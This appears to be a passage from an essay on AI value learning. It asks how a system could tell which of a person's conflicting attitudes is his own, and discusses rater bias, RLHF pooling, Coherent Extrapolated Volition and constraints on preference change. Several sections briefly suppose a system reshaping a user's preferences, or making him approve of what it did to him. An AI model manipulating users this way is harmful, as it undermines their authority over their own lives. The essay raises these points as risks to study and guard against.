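A learner might try to work out w from what people do. Many systems use a model called *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the probability that someone chooses an option is proportional to exp(βU). The number β measures how reliably he chooses what he values more. At β = 0 he chooses at random, and as β grows he comes closer to always choosing the option he values most.

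Suppose George treats people equally four times out of five and gives in to his pull toward discrimination the fifth time. If each choice fully satisfies one attitude and leaves the other unsatisfied, the odds of equal treatment under the model are exp(β(2w − 1)). George's odds are 4 to 1, so β(2w − 1) is about 1.39. If β is 2, w is about 0.85. If β is 4, w is about 0.67. If β is −2, w is about 0.15, which would mean that George mostly values discrimination and usually does the opposite of what he values.

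All of these descriptions fit his behaviour equally well. The last one sounds absurd, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that even a preference for simpler models cannot rule out such descriptions. The unwilling addict is a worse case for this method. He takes the drug every time, so under any model with a positive β, he values the drug more than refraining. A different conclusion requires some other basis for deciding which attitude is his own.

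### What each account would imply

The philosophical accounts offer such a basis, and so would asking observers about the person's true self. The table shows roughly how each would set w. None of the philosophers proposed a number, and an attitude can be a person's own without being one a machine should serve, so the entries translate their views into the formula's terms.

| What sets w | Addict (A = refraining) | Huck (A = reporting Jim) | Pierpont (A = his faith) |
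|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order volition | Near 1 | Unclear, since his belief that he ought to report Jim is not a wish about which desire moves him | Near 1 if he wholeheartedly wants his faith to win, undefined if he is ambivalent |
| Value judgment | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Cares | Near 1 if he does not care about the drug | Near 0, unless he also cares about something like respectable people's approval | In between if he would mourn the loss of either |
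| Integration | Uncertain after twenty years of addiction | Below 0.5 | In between, since both attitudes seem deep |
| Observer's true-self label | Probably high for most observers | Low for observers who oppose slavery | High for most conservatives, low for most liberals |

The accounts largely agree about the addict, at least early in his addiction, so a developer could build a system to help him without choosing among them. Huck's case is much harder, because a system that weights his attitudes by his value judgments will help him turn Jim in, while one that weights them by his cares will help him protect Jim.

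Only the last row depends on who is judging, so two systems that used true-self labels could give Pierpont opposite advice from the same information about him.

### What true-self labels have in their favour

A developer could collect true-self labels by describing people's conflicting attitudes to paid raters and asking which attitude is part of who each person really is, then train a model on the answers. This is practical because raters can answer after reading a paragraph, whereas finding out what someone cares about might take months of conversation.

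The labels would also tend to favour attitudes that the raters think are good. If the raters oppose slavery, a learner trained on their labels will favour Huck's sympathy, as most readers would want, and probably also George's belief in equality. A learner that used only the person's own reflective judgment would get George right but not Huck.

The labels might predict what people will later endorse. If George gets rid of his pull toward discrimination, he will probably be glad, and may say that the fair-minded man was the real George all along. The raters would then have predicted his later view correctly, even if they chose their label only because they approved of equality.

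But this works only if the person will later share the raters' standards. George already shares them. Liberal raters would predict that Pierpont will come to endorse his desire for men, while conservative raters would predict that he will endorse his faith. They cannot both be right. So the labels are most likely to predict endorsement where nearly everyone agrees about what is good. In those cases, a developer could ask the raters which attitude is morally better and get much the same prediction.

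True-self labels might still contain information beyond the raters' moral verdicts. The answers about alcoholism and the boss in Lee and Feldman's replication suggest that raters may draw on experience of how people change. If Kauppinen is right that raters also imagine a fuller psychology for the person, some of what they imagine may be true. To justify using the labels, a developer would have to show that the labels predict later endorsement better than the moral verdicts do.

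### Whose morals go into the label

The experiments on true selves were not about training AI systems, and none of the research on value learning described here cites them as evidence about raters. The claim that the same effect would appear in training data is therefore an inference. It is a fairly short one, because a value learner's raters would have to answer almost the same question that Knobe and Roedder asked their participants, which was what someone with conflicting attitudes values.

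If raters' morals influence their answers as those participants' morals did, the learner will absorb the raters' morals and present them as the person's own values. This would be worse than open moral advice. If a system told Pierpont that many people think he would live better with a man, he could answer that he disagrees with those people about God. But if it told him that he really values living with a man, his disagreement would look like evidence that he does not know himself.

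The advice could also change with the mix of raters, as a calculation from Lee and Feldman's results illustrates. On their nine-point scale, liberals rated changes in a liberal direction 1.22 points higher than changes in a conservative direction (6.11 against 4.89). Conservatives rated the conservative changes 1.06 points higher (6.63 against 5.57). In a pool containing only these two groups, let p be the share of conservatives. The pooled difference in favour of the liberal changes is then:

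1.22(1 − p) − 1.06p = 1.22 − 2.28p

This reaches zero when p is about 0.535. Once conservatives make up more than about 53.5% of the raters, the pooled ratings place the conservative changes closer to the true self.

| Conservatives in the pool | Pooled difference in favour of liberal changes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.22 |
| 25% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.08 |
| 53.5% | 0 |
| 75% | −0.49 |
| 100% | −1.06 |

Given the sampling error in the two gaps, the switching point could plausibly lie anywhere between about 48% and 59%. The actual sample had nearly twice as many liberals as conservatives, and across all 803 participants the liberal changes averaged 5.88 and the conservative changes 5.51. A developer who trained on those averages would teach the learner that liberal changes reveal the true self more than conservative ones, mainly because more liberals took part.

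The calculation is only an illustration. The eight items are separate changes, not two sides of one conflict, and nobody rated any of them in reverse, so we cannot conclude that a learner's advice to Pierpont would switch at 53.5%. The switching point in his case would depend on how strongly each group favoured its own answer.

A less obvious problem appears in the middle of the table, where the pool of raters is evenly divided and the difference almost disappears. A learner given only the average might set w near 0.5 and treat Pierpont as evenly torn between two attitudes. But the average would be near the middle because the raters disagreed, and it would be the same even if Pierpont had never felt any doubt.

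Developers already pool judgments in a similar way in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, where people compare a model's answers and the developers train the model toward the ones people prefer. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, recent research shows that the usual method is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, which uses only the order in which each rater ranks the options. With only two options, this is majority voting, so it makes no difference how strongly the raters feel. If each group votes as a bloc, the result switches when a group's share of the raters passes 50%.

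Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most raters do not notice certain kinds of discrimination, a system trained on their pooled judgments will cause harm. One remedy they suggest is to choose raters whom the harm would affect most, partly because such people tend to know more about it. That is a sensible way to find out what is harmful, but less useful for finding out what someone values. Jim is the person most affected by Huck's decision, and he knows better than anyone why Huck should not hand him over, but that does not give him special knowledge of Huck's mind.

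### What the person would endorse on reflection

Many proposals in AI research rely on what a person would want after reflection instead of on observers' labels. An early and influential example, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were". The goal is for all of humanity, but the method begins with individuals.

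In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred would want box B if he knew the facts. The question of which attitude is Fred's own doesn't arise, because he has only one goal and a mistaken belief about how to achieve it.

Yudkowsky's later examples do raise that question. Fred decides to murder Steve because he hates him, but rationalises the decision by saying that Steve hurts people. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky reasons that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, and concludes that the murder is not part of what Fred really wants.

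This is close to Frankfurt's view. Yudkowsky says that the procedure should include asking whether Fred wants a given desire to count. Pierpont, as a preacher, would presumably have said that his desire for men should not count, so w would be 1 in favour of his faith.

Fred's example is persuasive partly because murder is wrong, so we should also test a reversed case, as with George and Henry. Suppose Fred believes that honour requires him to kill Steve, but pity holds him back, and he wishes he felt no pity. If the AI makes him more like the person he wishes to be, it removes the pity that is Steve's only protection. Yudkowsky could answer that this Fred would give up his code of honour if he knew more and had talked it over with others. That may be right, but then Fred's wish to be a different person gives the wrong result on its own, and the outcome depends on what he would conclude from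 the rest of his reflection.

Reflection might lead Pierpont to different conclusions depending on how he went about it. He could spend a year thinking and praying in a monastery or a year among gay Christians, and both groups might be honest and well informed. If the year in the monastery left him committed to celibacy and the other year left him wanting a partner, each version of him would endorse his own conclusion. The system could not use what he would endorse on reflection to choose between the two routes, because that would depend on which route he took. If its designers chose the route that led to the better life, they would again be relying on their own moral views.

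Yudkowsky anticipated some of this. He used *spread* for cases where an extrapolation becomes unpredictable, *muddle* for cases where someone's wishes contradict each other, and *distance* for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. When spread and muddle are too great, he wanted the AI to leave the matter open or call a programmer rather than guess. He also wanted it to need much less certainty to prevent something than to bring it about. A system with these safeguards might warn Pierpont against an irreversible step in either direction without telling him which life was really his.

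Yudkowsky was even more cautious about people who help their friends. He thought a friend should not extrapolate beyond what the person would readily agree to, because our guesses are unreliable and we are too inclined to interfere for other people's own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should defer to him. An ordinary assistant, which knows its user only through conversation, seems closer to the friend than to the powerful AI Yudkowsky had in mind.

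Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard informed preferences as a partial solution. They think a system could model how someone reasons and infer what he would want if he thought harder. But people also change through drift, deliberate effort or adaptation to an oppressive or addictive environment, and their new preferences may be no better informed than the old ones. For example, an addict who stops minding his craving after twenty years of failure has not learned anything that makes the drug worth taking.

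They suggest training a general assistant to meet standards for a good assistant, which people would have to agree on. Such an assistant admits uncertainty about what someone values, accepts that some choices have no clearly best answer, and helps the person choose without trying to optimise his life. This seems right for Pierpont. But they also say that when someone wants to hurt another person out of anger, a good assistant might dissuade him from acting against his "better nature". That phrase implies that his good side is more truly him than his anger is. The assistant would not need this assumption, since it could simply object to the harm.

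### When reflection can be made to agree

A system that talks to someone every day may also change what that person will endorse. Kanwal and Tran (2026) build their proposal in *Constructive Alignment* around this possibility. They divide preferences into layers of short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of someone's identity, and abstract values. They say it is unclear which layer should have authority, and they propose limits on how a system may change a person over time.

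One limit concerns *inner coherence*. At each moment t, the system measures how far the layers disagree about what to do, a quantity written D(t) here for short. It then adds these amounts over the whole interaction, with a factor γ of at most 1 that can make later conflict count for less:

J = Σ γᵗ D(t)

The system may follow only policies that keep J below a fixed limit. If each layer assigns probabilities to actions, D could be a standard measure of how much those probabilities differ between layers. It would be zero if every layer assigned the same probabilities.

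This limit would stop a system from making Pierpont more and more miserable to keep him talking. But D falls to zero if he loses either his faith or his desire for men, so a policy that erased either one could satisfy the limit. Similarly, Huck would be more coherent if he stopped caring about Jim. Rewarding harmony doesn't determine which side of a conflict should give way, and Frankfurt's ideal of wholeheartedness has the same problem.

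Another limit, *reflective endorsement*, requires that the person at the end not be too dissatisfied with what happened along the way. This is a good safeguard for someone tempted to spend his savings on a whim. But if the system helped to form his final preferences, it could meet this limit by making him approve of what it did to him, as JoJo approves of his upbringing. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit manipulation, which might exclude such a system. A developer would then have to say which influences are manipulative, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that it is not obvious how to separate legitimate changes in someone's values from illegitimate ones.

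A stricter rule, which Kanwal and Tran attribute to Carroll and colleagues, would allow a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might have. Applied to Pierpont, it would permit help that neither his faith nor his desire opposes, such as help with his health or finances, but forbid pushing him toward the ministry or away from it. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would often recommend doing nothing. But doing nothing about the central conflict in someone's life may be the right policy if he has not asked the machine to settle it.

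### Language models as raters

Developers could also ask a language model to label people's attitudes. A model trained on human writing and ratings might well have picked up the good-true-self effect. No published experiment appears to have tested this.

The nearest evidence is about how language models attribute motives. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), researchers gave models a scenario in which Dr Bauer learns that Dr Schmitt has been billing an insurer for services he did not provide. The models rated 12 statements about what Bauer wanted and 16 about Bauer's character on a scale from 1 to 6. As the title indicates, models can make moral judgments like people's but attribute different motives. The models included DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, so newer systems may behave differently.

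The study is a reason not to assume that a model which shares our moral opinions will also share our view of what goes on inside people. It doesn't test true-self judgments directly, because motives and character are not the true self, and Bauer's story doesn't involve deciding which of two conflicting attitudes is really Bauer's own. A model might show a stronger good-true-self effect than human raters do, a weaker one, or none.

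Researchers could test this directly with little effort. They could write pairs of stories like George's and Henry's and ask the model which attitude belongs to the person's true self, then ask in a separate conversation which attitude is morally better. The stories should be new, because a model may have read the published ones along with their results. If the model's answers about the true self changed with its moral verdicts, its labels would have the same fault as human ones. The fault would also be harder to notice, because the model's labels would lack the disagreement that might alert a developer who used a mixed group of people.

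### Recording psychology and approval separately

The obvious remedy is to record the person's psychology separately from the raters' moral opinions, instead of asking raters one question that mixes the two. For each conflict, a developer could record what the person thinks he ought to do, which desire he wants to act on, what he would mourn losing, and how much of his life each attitude shapes. Raters would give their own moral opinion of each attitude in a separate field. The learner would set w from the psychological record and use the moral opinions only to decide which options to refuse to help with.

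This gives a better answer about Huck. Suppose the record shows that he sincerely thinks he ought to report Jim, and the developer has adopted Watson's account, so w is 0.9. The system can still refuse to help, because reporting Jim would send a man back into slavery. It doesn't have to tell Huck that he opposes slavery deep down. In Pierpont's case, neither life seriously wrongs anyone else, so the moral limits would allow both, and the advice would depend on the psychological record.

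Zhi-Xuan and colleagues support part of this approach when they criticize researchers for confusing different kinds of preference. A rater might say what would be good for himself, what would be best overall, or whether an answer meets a particular standard such as harmlessness. They argue that developers should treat such answers as information about what matters, not as the goal itself. A true-self label is ambiguous in the same way, since a rater may be describing Pierpont, recommending a life to him, or both.

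Asking separate questions will not remove all moral influence. Knobe's work on the chairman who harms the environment suggests that moral views affect even judgments about what someone did intentionally. But narrower questions may help. In the first experiment by Newman and colleagues, students' ratings of George's and Henry's feelings and beliefs did not differ significantly. That experiment was small, so developers would need to test that result on a much larger scale.

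For contested values, developers could check for moral bias by giving the same record to raters with opposing morals. If liberals and conservatives describe Pierpont's cares differently after reading the same interviews, their morals are probably affecting their judgments. The check fails where nearly everyone agrees. Raters who all oppose racism might all credit Henry with a deeper love of equality than the evidence supports, and comparing them would not reveal the error. Developers would need reversed pairs of stories for such cases.

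Measuring how much the raters' morals affect their labels and subtracting that amount could remove accurate information together with the bias, because a good attitude may sometimes really be the deeper one. Huck's sympathy, for example, does shape much of what he does on the raft.

Asking the person directly avoids relying on raters, but the questions can influence the answers. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often form preferences while being asked about them. For example, people like a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. A preacher who has never let himself imagine life with a man might begin to long for it when a system asks whether he would mourn giving it up, in which case the question would have helped create the attitude it was meant to measure.

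Even a perfect record would leave the developer with a choice. It might show that Pierpont thinks celibacy best, wants his faith to win, and would mourn the loss of either side. On Watson's account, w would then be near 1, but on the caring view it would be somewhere in between, and no further fact about Pierpont would settle which is right. The developer could show him the record and let him set the weight himself. That would respect his authority over his own life, but it would not be neutral between the theories, because in choosing which of his desires should prevail he would be forming a second-order volition.
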